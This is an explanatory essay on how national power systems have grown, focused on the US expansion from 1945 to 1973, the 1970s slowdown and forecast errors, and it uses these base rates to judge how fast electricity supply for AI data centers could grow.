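# How fast national power systems have grown, and what that implies for AI's electricity supply

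## How to measure the growth of a power system

A national power system is the power plants, transmission lines and local networks that supply a country with electricity. It grows when demand for electricity rises and somebody pays for more plants and wires. A few countries have expanded theirs very fast: the United States in the decades after 1945, France after 1974 with nuclear reactors, and China after 2002, mostly with coal. Since about 2015, power systems have also grown by adding solar panels and batteries, which depend more on factories than on large building sites.

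People who forecast artificial intelligence study past expansions of power systems because AI runs in data centers, which need power. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and considered four constraints that could stop that growth: power, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays. Power seemed the most likely to stop it first. The analysis also left open whether the US power supply could grow much faster than it had in the past, even with heavy spending. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing. The world's AI data centers already had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity in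 late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a forecast of AI now usually includes a forecast of how fast a country can add power. Past expansions are the obvious basis for that estimate.

### Capacity, generation and load

Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nameplate capacity is the manufacturer's figure. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) also publishes summer and winter capacities. *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* explains that these differ because the temperature of air and cooling water changes how much power a plant can deliver. Using nameplate capacity for the first year and summer capacity for the last gives the wrong growth rate.

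Generation is the electricity a plant produces over a period, in terawatt-hours (TWh). EIA's *How much electricity does a power plant generate?* calculates that a 100-megawatt plant running at full output for 365 days produces 876,000 megawatt-hours. A 1-gigawatt plant running at full output all year produces 8.76 TWh. That amount is called an average gigawatt, a convenient unit for comparing power plants with data centers. According to EIA, American utility-scale plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, which is about 506 average gigawatts.

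Epoch AI compared the country's 2023 capacity of about 1,200 GW with its average output of 477 GW. The gap exists largely because load, the power that customers draw from the system, rises and falls through the day and the year. Planners must cover its highest level, the peak load, which may last a few hours in a heatwave. They want firm capacity (capacity they can count on at that moment) to exceed the expected peak by a reserve margin. Much of the generating fleet is therefore partly idle most of the time, and a system can add a lot of capacity for the peak while its annual generation hardly changes.

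The capacity factor connects the two quantities. It is a plant's actual generation divided by what it would have produced at full output all year:

capacity factor = generation ÷ (capacity × 8,760 hours)

In 2025, US capacity factors averaged 91.1 percent for nuclear plants, 33.8 percent for wind and 24.0 percent for solar panels, according to EIA's *Table 4.08.B. Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*. North American Clean Energy's *During the past year renewables battery storage added 61.3 GW* cites an EIA figure of 58.4 percent for natural gas.

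Suppose a utility opens a 1 GW solar plant and a 1 GW gas plant on the same day, and both perform at these averages.

- Solar: 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.240 = 2.1 TWh a year
- Gas: 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.584 = 5.1 TWh a year

The utility would need about 2.4 GW of solar to generate as much energy in a year as the gas plant, even though a count of new capacity treats the two plants as equal.

The two percentages also have different causes. The solar figure depends on sunlight and in 2025 ranged from 13.1 percent in December to 31.9 percent in June and July. The gas figure depends on fuel prices and on how often grid operators call on the plant. For combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second, steam turbine, it rose from 40 percent in 2008 to 57 percent in 2022, according to EIA data reported by the American Public Power Association. A country with underused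 gas or coal plants can therefore raise generation for some years without building anything. A historian who looks only at generation may mistake heavier use of old plants for new construction.

Neither annual figure measures how much power a plant can supply when demand peaks. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) assumes that planners can rely on about 80 percent of gas capacity at those times, and divides solar capacity by five before counting it as supply for data centers. Both adjustments are rough, but the second reduces 200 GW of new solar to 40 GW.

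### Growth rates and doubling times

If a system generates E₀ in the first year and Eₙ after n years, its compound annual growth rate g is:

g = (Eₙ ÷ E₀)^(1/n) − 1

The time the system needs to double at that rate is:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 7 percent a year, the doubling time is 10.2 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a close estimate, with output doubling in about 20 years at 3.5 percent and about 35 years at 2 percent. Compounding makes a steady growth rate harder to sustain than it sounds. A system that grows 7 percent a year adds about as much annual output each decade as it had built up in its entire earlier history, so it must add twice as much in the second decade as in the first.

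The measured growth rate also depends on the start and end years. In *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* (2025), the data scientist Hannah Ritchie points out that some of the largest annual gains in American electricity generation were recoveries from a sharp drop the year before. A rate measured from a recession to a boom will overstate the long-run pace, which is one reason to prefer averages over a decade or more.

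### Four measures that rank countries differently

Percentage growth makes small systems seem to grow quickly. Ritchie compares this to her newsletter, which doubled its output with its second post. In her figures for the United States, percentage growth was fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, but the largest absolute additions came in the 1970s. Two other common measures are the generation added per inhabitant and the new capacity built in a year as a share of existing capacity. The invented countries below show how much the four measures can differ.

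| | Generation | Population | Growth in generation | Added generation | Added per person | New capacity as share of existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 TWh | 50 million | 10% | 5 TWh | 100 kWh | 9% |
| Country B | 4,000 TWh | 400 million | 2.5% | 100 TWh | 250 kWh | 4% |
| Country C | 100 TWh | 10 million | 6% | 6 TWh | 600 kWh | 5% |
| Country D | 500 TWh | 100 million | 1% | 5 TWh | 50 kWh | 12% |

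Each country comes first on one measure. A has the highest percentage growth because it is poor and starts from little. B adds the most electricity because it is so large that even a modest percentage increase is a great deal. C adds the most per person because it has few people and a large building program for its size. D builds the most new capacity, but its total output barely grows because most of the output from its new solar farms replaces that of the old coal plants it is closing.

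The right measure depends on the question. Absolute additions, in gigawatts, help show whether factories and construction crews can deliver, and they can be compared directly with a new load such as a group of data centers, whatever the size of the country. Percentages allow comparison between systems of different sizes, but they favor small ones. Additions per person crudely adjust for the size of the workforce and economy behind the effort. New capacity as a share of the existing fleet measures how much construction a system takes on for its size, including replacement, but it should be reported with a capacity factor, because 12 percent more capacity from solar panels produces much less energy than the same increase from reactors.

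None of these metrics measures demand directly. Ritchie warns against equating generation with demand, since customers may want more electricity than the system supplies.

### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. Forecasters use the base rate as a starting estimate. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued for this approach in *Intuitive Prediction*. They distinguished case data (what one knows about the project at hand) from base-rate data (the spread of outcomes in similar projects). People rely on case data even when they have little of it. In one of the paper's examples, engineers underestimated how long power station repairs would take. A plan can go wrong in many unlikely ways, and people are bad at intuitively adding up the small chances. The remedy is to ask how long such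 projects usually take. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) later called reasoning from the details of one's own case the "inside view" and reasoning from comparable cases the "outside view".

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. They proposed a correction:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

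Here r is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and actual outcomes. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. If a forecaster expects a power system to grow 8 percent a year, comparable systems averaged 3 percent, and r is 0.4, the corrected estimate is 5 percent.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A broad class, such as every country in every decade since 1945, gives good statistics, but its cases may have little in common with the one being forecast. A narrow class resembles that case better, but it has few members, and the new case may fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky gave the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 as an example of a question with hardly any relevant base-rate data. Historians remember the expansions in the United States, France and China because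 they were fast, so a forecaster who adjusts an estimate toward the average of the three will move it toward an exceptional outcome.

Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, review two objections to using energy history this way. The first is that the causes of a historical rate can't be inferred from the rate itself. The second is that the future will differ from the past because policies will be stronger, technology will be cheaper or latecomers will learn from pioneers. They reply to the second that policy, falling costs and imitation were also at work in the past, along with resistance that partly cancelled their effects, so a forecaster who expects faster growth has to explain why the balance will change. That is a reasonable requirement, though the balance could still change.

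### Typical speed, demonstrated maximum, physical ceiling

If a country's power system grew 7 percent a year for two decades, a forecaster might treat that as a typical speed, meaning what systems in similar circumstances usually manage. Supporting that claim requires a reference class that includes slow and failed expansions. The forecaster might instead treat it as a demonstrated maximum, the fastest pace on record, which shows that the true limit under the conditions of the time was at least that high. Growth statistics alone cannot establish a physical ceiling, which is the speed that no amount of money or political will could exceed, given the available factories, trained workers, materials and sites. Establishing one requires a study of the supply chain.

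A record growth rate shows how fast a power system grew, which may reflect how much electricity was wanted rather than how fast the system could have grown. Writers easily confuse the two, usually by treating the record as the limit. Jewell and Cherp illustrate a related distinction, between what is feasible and what is probable, with a woman who has a boat and is learning to sail. She can feasibly cross a lake, but whether she probably will also depends on whether she needs anything on the other side.

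American electricity consumption was flat for nearly two decades. EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) attributes this to efficiency gains and a shift from manufacturing to services, which offset the growth of population and the economy. Epoch AI concludes that flat supply is poor evidence of an inability to build, and adds that electricity prices, after inflation, barely moved over the same period. If customers had been bidding for power that nobody could supply, prices should have risen. The price evidence is limited because regulators set many American electricity prices on the basis of cost, but together with the consumption data it makes a good argument that demand was the limit. It doesn't show how fast the country can add power, and that ability may have declined during the flat years, because suppliers close factories and skilled workers leave when orders stop.

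### Six conditions behind a fast expansion

One country's growth rate is a guide to another's only to the extent that the causes of that growth are present in both. Six conditions are worth checking in every case. They often occur together (a state monopoly can provide several at once), so we cannot tell from a handful of historical cases how much each contributed.

1. Assured recovery of costs. Under rate-of-return regulation a monopoly utility charges prices that cover its approved costs plus a set return on its investment, so customers carry much of the risk that a plant turns out to be unnecessary. A merchant generator sells at market prices with no such guarantee. It carries the risk itself and has good reason to wait.

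2. A buyer or planner large enough to place repeat orders. Ten utilities that each order one plant, to ten specifications, give a manufacturer much less to plan around than one utility that orders ten.

3. Supplier capacity and repeated designs. Somebody must make the turbines, boilers, reactors or panels, and crews work faster on a design they have built before. Small components can hold up large ones: Epoch AI found in 2024 that new transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, could have a lead time of up to two years from order to delivery.

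4. Quick siting and permits. A finished plant is useless without a connection. In the United States new plants wait in an interconnection queue while the grid operator studies what they will do to the network, and according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* the median wait has gone from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Transmission lines typically take about ten years.

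5. Cheap long-term capital. Power plants cost a great deal before they earn anything. A utility that borrows $1 billion and repays it in equal installments over 30 years pays about $58 million a year at 4 percent interest and about $106 million at 10 percent. For reactors, dams and solar farms, which spend little or nothing on fuel, the interest rate can decide whether the project happens at all.

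6. Confidence in future demand. A plant takes years to build and then runs for decades, so the decision rests on a forecast. If demand falls short, the country is left with overcapacity, more plant than its load and a normal reserve margin require. Fear of that outcome can slow construction even where money and equipment are available, and Epoch AI suspects that doubt about future demand is one reason why spending on new American power supply had stayed fairly cautious through 2025.

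## The United States, 1945 to 1973: demand that doubled every ten years

Between 1950 and 1973, American power plants increased their annual output from 334 to 1,864 TWh. Output grew 7.8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years. Private companies did most of the building, and until about 1970 the price of electricity usually fell, even without adjusting for inflation.

### Generation, capacity and peak load

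EIA's *Electricity Net Generation* gives annual output from 1949. EIA's *Electric Net Summer Capacity* gives the size of the generating fleet, at five-year intervals for most of this period.

| Period | Generation (TWh) | Growth per year | Added per year | Capacity (GW) | Growth per year | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 334 to 759 | 8.6% | 43 TWh | 69 to 167 | 9.2% | 9.8 GW |
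| 1960–70 | 759 to 1,535 | 7.3% | 78 TWh | 167 to 336 | 7.2% | 16.9 GW |
| 1970–73 | 1,535 to 1,864 | 6.7% | 110 TWh | – | – | – |

The Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* has a longer series that covers the first postwar years and includes the electricity that factories generated for themselves. Total use was 275 TWh in 1945, hardly changed in 1946 as war production ended, and reached 396 TWh in 1950, growing by an average of 7.6 percent a year.

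The annual growth rate fell slightly after 1960, while the number of terawatt-hours added each year nearly doubled. Ritchie's round figure of 40 TWh a year for both decades fits only the 1950s. Generating capacity in the 1960s was between an eighth and a quarter of the 1,297 GW in place in April 2026 according to the 2026 edition of EIA's *Electric Net Summer Capacity*.

Growth was uneven in the 1950s, with 15.5 percent in 1955 and 2.2 percent in 1958. From 1961 to 1973 it stayed between 5.0 and 9.4 percent every year. Almost all of the growth came from new plants. Utilities were not running their plants any harder, since the fleet's capacity factor, based on summer capacity, was 55 percent in 1950 and 52 percent in 1960 and 1970. During the recovery from the Depression, by contrast, utilities had idle plants to bring back into use, so from 1932 to 1941 generation grew by more than 8 percent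 a year while capacity grew by less than 2.5 percent.

Peak load is harder to trace because EIA's series, in *Electric Noncoincident Peak Load and Capacity Margin*, begins only in 1986. *Status of the Electric Utility Industry in the United States of America* (Fleger, 1961) gives figures for the private utilities, which generated about 77 percent of utility power. Fleger led their trade association. In 1960 these utilities had 127 GW of capacity and a peak load of about 105 GW, a reserve margin of 21 percent. They expected the peak to grow about 8 percent a year, reaching 226.5 GW in 1970, and planned to reduce the reserve margin to 16 percent.

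### Why the published growth rates differ

Published rates for this period run from about 7 to 9.5 percent a year. Most are correct, but they measure different things.

The growth rates differ partly because the series count different plants. The EIA series counts utilities but, among industrial generators, only hydroelectric plants, according to a footnote in the 2011 edition of EIA's *Electricity Net Generation*. The Census series counts all industrial generation, which Fleger put at 87.5 TWh in 1960. Factories' own plants supplied about 15 percent of the national total in 1950 and about 10 percent in 1960. Some of the utilities' growth therefore came from a shift from factories' own plants to utilities, so the lower Census rate is the better one for forecasters who want the growth of total electricity use.

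Deliveries to customers grew faster than generation. EIA's *Electricity Overview* shows that losses between plants and customers fell from 13 percent of supply in 1950 to 10 percent in 1960.

Capacity grew even faster, because the country began the 1950s short of generating capacity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Last Great Electrical Buildout and Our Future* (2026) quotes President Truman's 1951 warning that electricity would become "increasingly short throughout the country". The essay compares capacity growth of 9.5 percent a year in the 1950s with a forecast that use of the American grid will now grow 5.7 percent a year. The forecast is for energy, not capacity, so the comparable 1950s figure is 8.6 percent a year for generation or 9.0 percent for deliveries.

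Rabinowitz's *Advanced Power Transmission of the Future* repeats another common claim, that capacity grew from 175 to 325 GW in the 1960s, or 6.4 percent a year, but doesn't specify whether this is nameplate or summer capacity. EIA's figures of 167 and 336 GW, which imply growth of 7.2 percent a year, are better because they come with a definition.

| Rate per year | What grew | Years |
|---|---|---|
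| 7.15% | Electricity use, long-term average | to about 1960 |
| 7.4% | Electricity use, including factories' own generation | 1945–70 |
| 7.8% | Utility generation | 1950–73 |
| 7.9% | Electricity use, including factories' own generation | 1950–60 |
| 8.6% | Utility generation | 1950–60 |
| 9.0% | Electricity delivered to customers | 1950–60 |
| 9.2% | Net summer capacity | 1950–60 |

The familiar "7 percent, doubling every ten years" is a good description of the long run and slightly too low for the postwar decades.

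### How growth made electricity cheaper

The historian Richard Hirsh wrote the standard account of how this system worked and why it stopped working. *Fifteen Years Later* (Hirsh, 2013) describes a "utility consensus" that formed in the early 1900s. Managers, politicians, investors, engineers and customers came to support state-regulated local monopolies because a monopoly could use larger machines than competing firms, and so sell more electricity at a lower unit cost.

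The cost reductions began in the power plant. Fleger's charts show generating units growing from 45 to 500 megawatts in about four decades. A turbine ten times as powerful does not need ten times the steel, land or operators. For 10 to 15 years after the war, utilities spent roughly the same amount to build each kilowatt of new capacity, even though wages and material prices rose.

Hotter steam saved fuel. Thermodynamics limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

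maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cooling side ÷ temperature of the steam)

with both temperatures in kelvin. If the cooling side is at 38°C, steam at 750°F (399°C), an advanced temperature in 1930, has a limit of 54 percent. At 1,200°F (649°C), which the most advanced plant reached in 1959, the limit is 66 percent. Real plants achieve much less, but they improved too. The average plant burned just under 15,000 British thermal units of fuel per kilowatt-hour in 1950 and about 10,800 in 1960, so a ton of coal produced nearly 40 percent more electricity.

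A utility that depends on one large turbine needs a backup of the same size. Transmission lines between companies let them share reserves, so each could build a larger unit than demand from its own customers could have justified. By 1961 most utilities had joined their networks, and in some regions seven or eight of them used a shared control room to decide every hour which plants to run.

Regulators passed much of the saving on to customers. Residential electricity prices fell by about 3 percent a year in the late 1940s, 1 percent a year in the 1950s and more than 1.5 percent a year in the 1960s, while most other prices rose.

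Utilities then sold the additional electricity through a national campaign, "Live Better Electrically", which advertised the all-electric home in magazines. Appliance makers joined in. General Electric and Westinghouse made both refrigerators and turbines, so selling appliances also increased demand for their power plant equipment. Fleger counted 15 major appliances in use that were unknown ten years earlier. Lighting's share of household electricity fell from about 95 percent in 1915 to 22 percent in 1959, while the average household's total use grew to almost thirteen times its 1915 level.

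The campaigns also aimed to sell electricity when demand was low. A power plant costs nearly as much to own when it stands idle, so a sale outside the peak brings in revenue without requiring a new plant. But in the warmer states, air conditioning made up a quarter to a third of the load and could move the yearly peak from early winter to summer. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that some regions that had built too little capacity had brownouts (drops in voltage). The companies responded by promoting electric heating to increase winter sales.

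Higher sales justified the next plant, which was larger and cheaper per unit than the last, and the cycle repeated. The engineering gains behind this cycle had weakened by the late 1960s. The average steam plant more than doubled in size during that decade, but its fuel use per kilowatt-hour fell only from about 10,800 to 10,500 British thermal units. Hirsh calls this "technological stasis" and attributes it partly to hardware and partly to the behavior of executives, engineers and manufacturers. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, he argued in an earlier book on the industry that decades of success with one technology had laid the groundwork for the decline, and that most managers did not recognize the problem or did not want to. Demand still kept growing for a few more years.

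### Rate-of-return regulation

State commissions set the price of electricity with a formula:

allowed revenue = operating costs + allowed return × invested capital

Fleger reported that private utilities had about $4.50 of plant for every dollar of annual revenue, compared with 47 cents in ordinary manufacturing, and that they earned a return of about 5 to 6 percent. A utility with those proportions might have $450 million of invested capital, $73 million of operating costs (fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation) and an allowed return of 6 percent:

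$73 million + 6% × $450 million = $100 million

If it sells 6 TWh a year, the average price is 1.67 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose the utility invests another $100 million in a plant and lines. Operating costs rise by $12 million, and sales rise to 7.5 TWh:

$85 million + 6% × $550 million = $118 million

The price falls to 1.57 cents. Investors receive $33 million instead of $27 million and customers pay 6 percent less per unit, so the commission has little reason to object. But if sales stay at 6 TWh, the same investment raises the price to 1.97 cents. Investors and customers could both gain from new plants as long as load kept growing.

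The formula gives a utility no profit on fuel or wages, which it merely recovers. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that this rewards capital spending. Let r be the utility's cost of capital, s the return that the commission allows, and K its invested capital. The utility's profit above the cost of its capital is:

(s − r) × K

If s is higher than r, the utility can raise this profit only by increasing K. Suppose r is 5 percent, s is 6 percent, and the utility can spend another $100 million on a more elaborate plant that saves $4 million of fuel a year. The capital costs $5 million a year, so the project wastes $1 million a year. The utility still gains $1 million, because it collects $6 million from its customers for that capital. The customers pay $6 million more for capital and $4 million less for fuel, a net loss of $2 million.

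A firm that minimizes its costs combines capital and labor until the ratio of their marginal products equals r ÷ w, where r is the cost of capital and w is the wage. For Averch and Johnson's regulated firm, the ratio equals (r − a) ÷ w, where a is positive only because the allowed rate of return, s, exceeds r. The firm therefore chooses its plant as if capital cost less than it does.

It is uncertain how much this mattered in practice. The argument fails if s is no higher than r, and r is hard to measure because it includes the return that shareholders privately require. Fleger stressed that commissions did not guarantee the return. Commissions also reviewed prices only occasionally. Between reviews a utility kept whatever it saved, so it had a reason to avoid waste of every kind.

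The theory also concerns how much capital a utility uses for a given output, so it explains little about why output grew, but it does help explain why managers liked growth. A commission could refuse to let a utility charge customers for an idle plant, so rising sales were the safest way to expand its capital stock. Profit can't have been the only motive for building, because state and local utilities and cooperatives had no shareholders to reward, and their share of national generation rose from about 6.5 percent in 1950 to almost 8.5 percent in 1960.

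### Money, suppliers, sites and lead times

A utility received its monopoly on condition that it served the customers in its territory, and state commissions were responsible for ensuring adequate service. Managers therefore had an incentive to build early, since they had to answer for a shortage while customers paid for a moderate surplus.

Utilities borrowed at low interest rates, which Fleger attributed to their stable earnings. People kept their lights and refrigerators on even in a recession. Private utilities were spending about $3.2 billion a year on plant and equipment, and they held 12 percent of all the capital invested in American business.

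Government agencies and cooperatives, which produced 23 percent of utility power in 1960, borrowed on even better terms, paying little or no interest on government funds. They also paid no federal income tax. Fleger, who represented their competitors, concluded that taxpayers were paying for the low prices these agencies and cooperatives charged. Federal dams and power plants reached their highest share of national generation, just over 17 percent, in 1957. The Rural Electrification Administration lent money to farm cooperatives for lines that private companies had not found worth building. The share of American farms with electricity rose from just under half in 1945 to almost 80 percent in 1950. This also helped private utilities, which supplied about 38 percent of the cooperatives' electricity.

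With some 400 private companies and many public ones, the country had no single buyer to place repeat orders, but concentration among the suppliers partly made up for this. *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (After the American Century, 2025) recounts how General Electric and Westinghouse dominated the equipment market by the mid-1890s and pooled their patents in 1895. The two firms were still the main turbine makers after the war. A manufacturer that sold to utilities all over the country could develop a larger turbine and spread the cost over many orders. Manufacturers also did most of the research outside nuclear power. They spent $100 million to $125 million a year on work for the utilities, which themselves spent just over $8 million.

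Permits rarely delayed a plant. Hirsh describes the "easy approvals" state regulators gave new power plants before the 1970s. No federal permit required an environmental impact statement until the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 then made coal plants in particular more expensive.

National statistics on lead times are scarce for these years, but a coal, oil or gas plant of the 1950s or 1960s generally took three to five years from order to operation. By the mid-1970s, planning and building a large plant took about ten. Longer lead times give forecasting errors more time to grow. If a utility plans for growth of 7.5 percent a year and demand grows by 5 percent, the load it planned for is 10 percent above the actual load after four years and 27 percent above it after ten. Short lead times limited the damage from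 a mistaken forecast, because demand soon grew enough to use the surplus.

The forecasts were also accurate. In 1961 Fleger's association added up its members' predictions and separately estimated demand from national income and industrial production. Both methods implied that output would double by 1970, which it did almost exactly. The agreement between the methods was weaker evidence than it seemed, since both relied on the same history of steady growth, but after a decade of accurate forecasts few managers had reason to doubt them. President Lyndon Johnson's *Letter to the Chairman, Federal Power Commission* (1964) projected that electricity needs would double or triple by 1980. Tripling in 16 years means growth of 7.1 percent a year, so the high end of his range continued the existing trend.

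### Favorable institutions or strong demand?

One explanation for the growth in these decades is that the United States had made it unusually easy to build. Utilities could recover their costs, borrow cheaply and get permits quickly, and they had good reason to want more load. The other is that families wanted refrigerators and air conditioners, industry wanted electric motors, and almost any workable system would have met that demand.

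Prices are the best evidence that institutions mattered. If demand had outrun what utilities could build, regulators would have faced pressure to raise prices, or customers would have faced long shortages. After the early 1950s there were local brownouts, but nationally prices fell and reserves stayed comfortable. Demand alone can't explain that, although the two explanations overlap because low prices and advertising created part of the demand. Fleger noted that electricity use had grown slightly more than twice as fast as the economy. If use had only kept pace with the economy, it would have grown about 3.5 percent a year. The rest of the growth came from cheaper electricity, new appliances and the replacement of other fuels, all of which utilities influenced.

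The best evidence that demand drove the growth comes from other countries. Electricity use in western Europe also grew about 7 percent a year before 1974, according to Rabinowitz, although state-owned utilities supplied much of it. Canadian generating capacity grew about 9 percent a year in the 1950s. The Soviet Union, which had no shareholders, state commissions or "Live Better Electrically" marketing campaign, raised its generation from 91 TWh in 1950 to 740 TWh in 1970, or 11 percent a year from a much smaller base. Fast growth therefore did not require the American form of regulation. But nearly all of these systems had monopoly suppliers that could plan years ahead and count on customers or taxpayers to cover their costs, so they offer little evidence about whether a system of merchant generators would have grown as fast.

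The government's atomic-energy plants added demand that didn't depend on households or prices. They used most of their power to enrich uranium. In the Census Bureau series, their consumption rose from 4 TWh in 1950 to 61 TWh in 1956, which was about a fifth of the country's total increase. A few large customers with urgent needs can evidently account for a substantial part of a national expansion, at least for a few years.

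The early 1950s also offer a rough test of whether demand or construction determined how fast capacity grew. Capacity was short when Truman gave his warning, and utilities expanded it by 10.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1955. Growth then slowed to 7.9 percent a year in the second half of the decade and 7.0 percent in the first half of the 1960s, even though plants were still easy to approve and interest rates were still low. Utilities could probably have built faster then if customers had wanted more electricity. Demand therefore seems to have determined the growth rate, while the institutions allowed supply to follow within a few years and at a falling price. If so, the 7 to 8 percent of the 1960s is typical of a well-supplied system with growing demand, and the 10.5 percent of the early 1950s is the demonstrated maximum. However, utilities reached that maximum with a small fleet, by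 adding 9 GW a year, about half of what they added each year in the 1960s.

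## The United States, 1970 to 2005: growth ends, forecasts fail, and a gas boom follows

During the 1970s, growth in American electricity use fell from about 7 percent a year to between 2 and 3 percent. Utilities took almost a decade to accept the change, and by then they had started many more plants than the country needed. Around 2000, a different group of companies built natural gas plants faster than the utilities had ever built plants of any kind, and several of those companies went bankrupt.

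### Why electricity stopped getting cheaper

The postwar cycle worked only as long as each new plant produced cheaper electricity than the last. Average thermal efficiency, the share of a fuel's heat that a plant turns into electricity, rose from 22 percent in 1947 to about 33 percent in the late 1950s and then stopped rising, according to economist Robert Gordon's *Forward into the Past* (1992). The theoretical limit for these steam plants was about 48 percent, but the few that reached 40 percent needed exotic, expensive steels. Raising the steam temperature by 100°F between the 1950s and the 1960s increased corrosion fiftyfold, so the newest plants spent more time shut for repairs.

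Manufacturers could still cut costs by making units bigger. Engineers used a "six-tenths" rule for this:

cost ratio = (size ratio)^0.6

A unit twice as large costs 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as much, so each kilowatt costs 24 percent less. Before the war, manufacturers usually fixed the faults in one design before attempting a bigger one. After the war, as utilities struggled to keep up with demand, manufacturers designed the next size before the previous one had run for long.

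The very large units broke down often. *Availability of Fossil-Fired Steam Power Plants* (Anson, 1977), written for the industry's research institute, analyzed ten years of records from private utilities.

| Unit size | Share of time available, 1964–73 | Forced outage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60–89 MW | 91.7% | 2.0% |
| 200–389 MW | 85.9% | 4.9% |
| 390–599 MW | 79.6% | 8.9% |
| 600 MW and larger | 72.9% | 16.5% |

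Under the six-tenths rule, a 600 MW unit should cost 24 percent less per kilowatt than a 300 MW unit. But the larger unit is available 73 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the smaller one, so each available kilowatt costs only 11 percent less. A utility with the larger unit also needs a larger backup, and it pays $100,000 to $300,000 a day for replacement power during a breakdown. Boiler tubes, turbine blades, condensers and feed pumps caused the most expensive failures. Most of the largest units were young, and new plants usually have early faults, so age probably explains some of the gap in availability.

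Gordon thinks it more likely that generating units stopped growing because technology had reached a limit than because demand had weakened. Utilities that built new plants in the late 1940s installed an average of two units in each, which made little sense if manufacturers could have sold them one larger, cheaper machine. Units had therefore grown as fast as metallurgy allowed, and by about 1970 metallurgy no longer allowed them to grow further. The timing supports him, because productivity growth was already slowing before the oil embargo of October 1973. Output per hour of work at electric utilities grew 6.4 percent a year from 1963 to 1968 and 4.6 percent from 1968 to 1973. The inflation-adjusted price of electricity had also stopped falling before the embargo.

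The embargo and the inflation that followed made a gradual problem acute. *Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* (Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill, 1984) reports that electricity prices were 24 percent higher in 1974 than in 1973, and that sales fell for the first time since the war. From 1973 to 1982 the average price of electricity rose 12 percent a year, compared with 7 percent for prices in general.

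Rising interest rates and longer construction times added to the cost of large plants before they opened. The yield on top-rated corporate bonds rose from about 4.5 percent in 1965 to 14 percent in 1981. For a plant that needs $1 billion of construction work, spread evenly over the building period, four years of construction at 5 percent interest adds about $80 million in interest before the plant opens. Ten years at 12 percent adds about $755 million.

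Environmental law contributed to both the delay and the cost. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to do its own review of each reactor's environmental effects. The commission issued hardly any reactor licenses for the next year and a half. Coal plants needed equipment to remove pollution from their smoke. Gordon, who also interviewed plant managers, judged that environmental rules contributed to the industry's falling productivity, but less than the failure of the large machines did.

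### Ten-year forecasts and what happened

Load grew 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972. Growth slowed to 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984) by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. Kaufman and colleagues put sales growth over the same years at 2.1 percent a year.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, added up its members' ten-year forecasts every year. In the first set, from 1974, forecast growth was still more than 7 percent a year. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) describes how each later forecast was lower than the one before. On a chart, the forecasts form a fan because each year's line rises less steeply than the last. The table's forecasts come from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Analysis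 Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994), and its outcomes are the growth of electricity sales over the next ten years in EIA's statistics.

| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Error in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 2.3% | 38% too high |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 30% too high |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 2.5% | 24% too high |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 2.6% | 14% too high |
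| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 1% too low |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4% too low |

Planners took from 1974 until about 1983 to correct their forecasts, roughly as long as it took to build a large plant. They then overcorrected slightly. Actual demand ran a little above the forecasts for several years after 1987, according to Hudson (1993) in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*.

Most utilities in the early 1970s had extended a trend line without considering prices or economic growth. A simple model with both would have warned them:

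growth in demand ≈ a × economic growth − b × growth in real electricity price

OTA set a at 1 and the long-run value of b between 0.5 and 1. Real electricity prices fell by 0.8 percent a year in the decade before 1973, according to Gordon, and rose by about 4 percent a year between 1970 and 1982, according to OTA. That change alone would eventually reduce growth by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Growth actually fell by 4.5 points, and the economy also slowed, so prices and the economy can account for the whole drop. But analysts had estimated b from differences between states before 1972, so the match may be partly luck.

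The full effect of a price increase takes years because customers respond mainly when they replace a furnace, a motor or a house. OTA put the short-run value of b at 0.1 to 0.2. After a 10 percent price rise, demand would fall by 1 or 2 percent at first and by 5 to 10 percent eventually. A planner could reasonably blame the 1974 drop on the recession and expect the old trend to resume. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* offers a similar explanation for the errors of 1974 to 1983. Forecasters had not expected the economy to slow, and they either thought high electricity prices would not last or underestimated how strongly customers would react.

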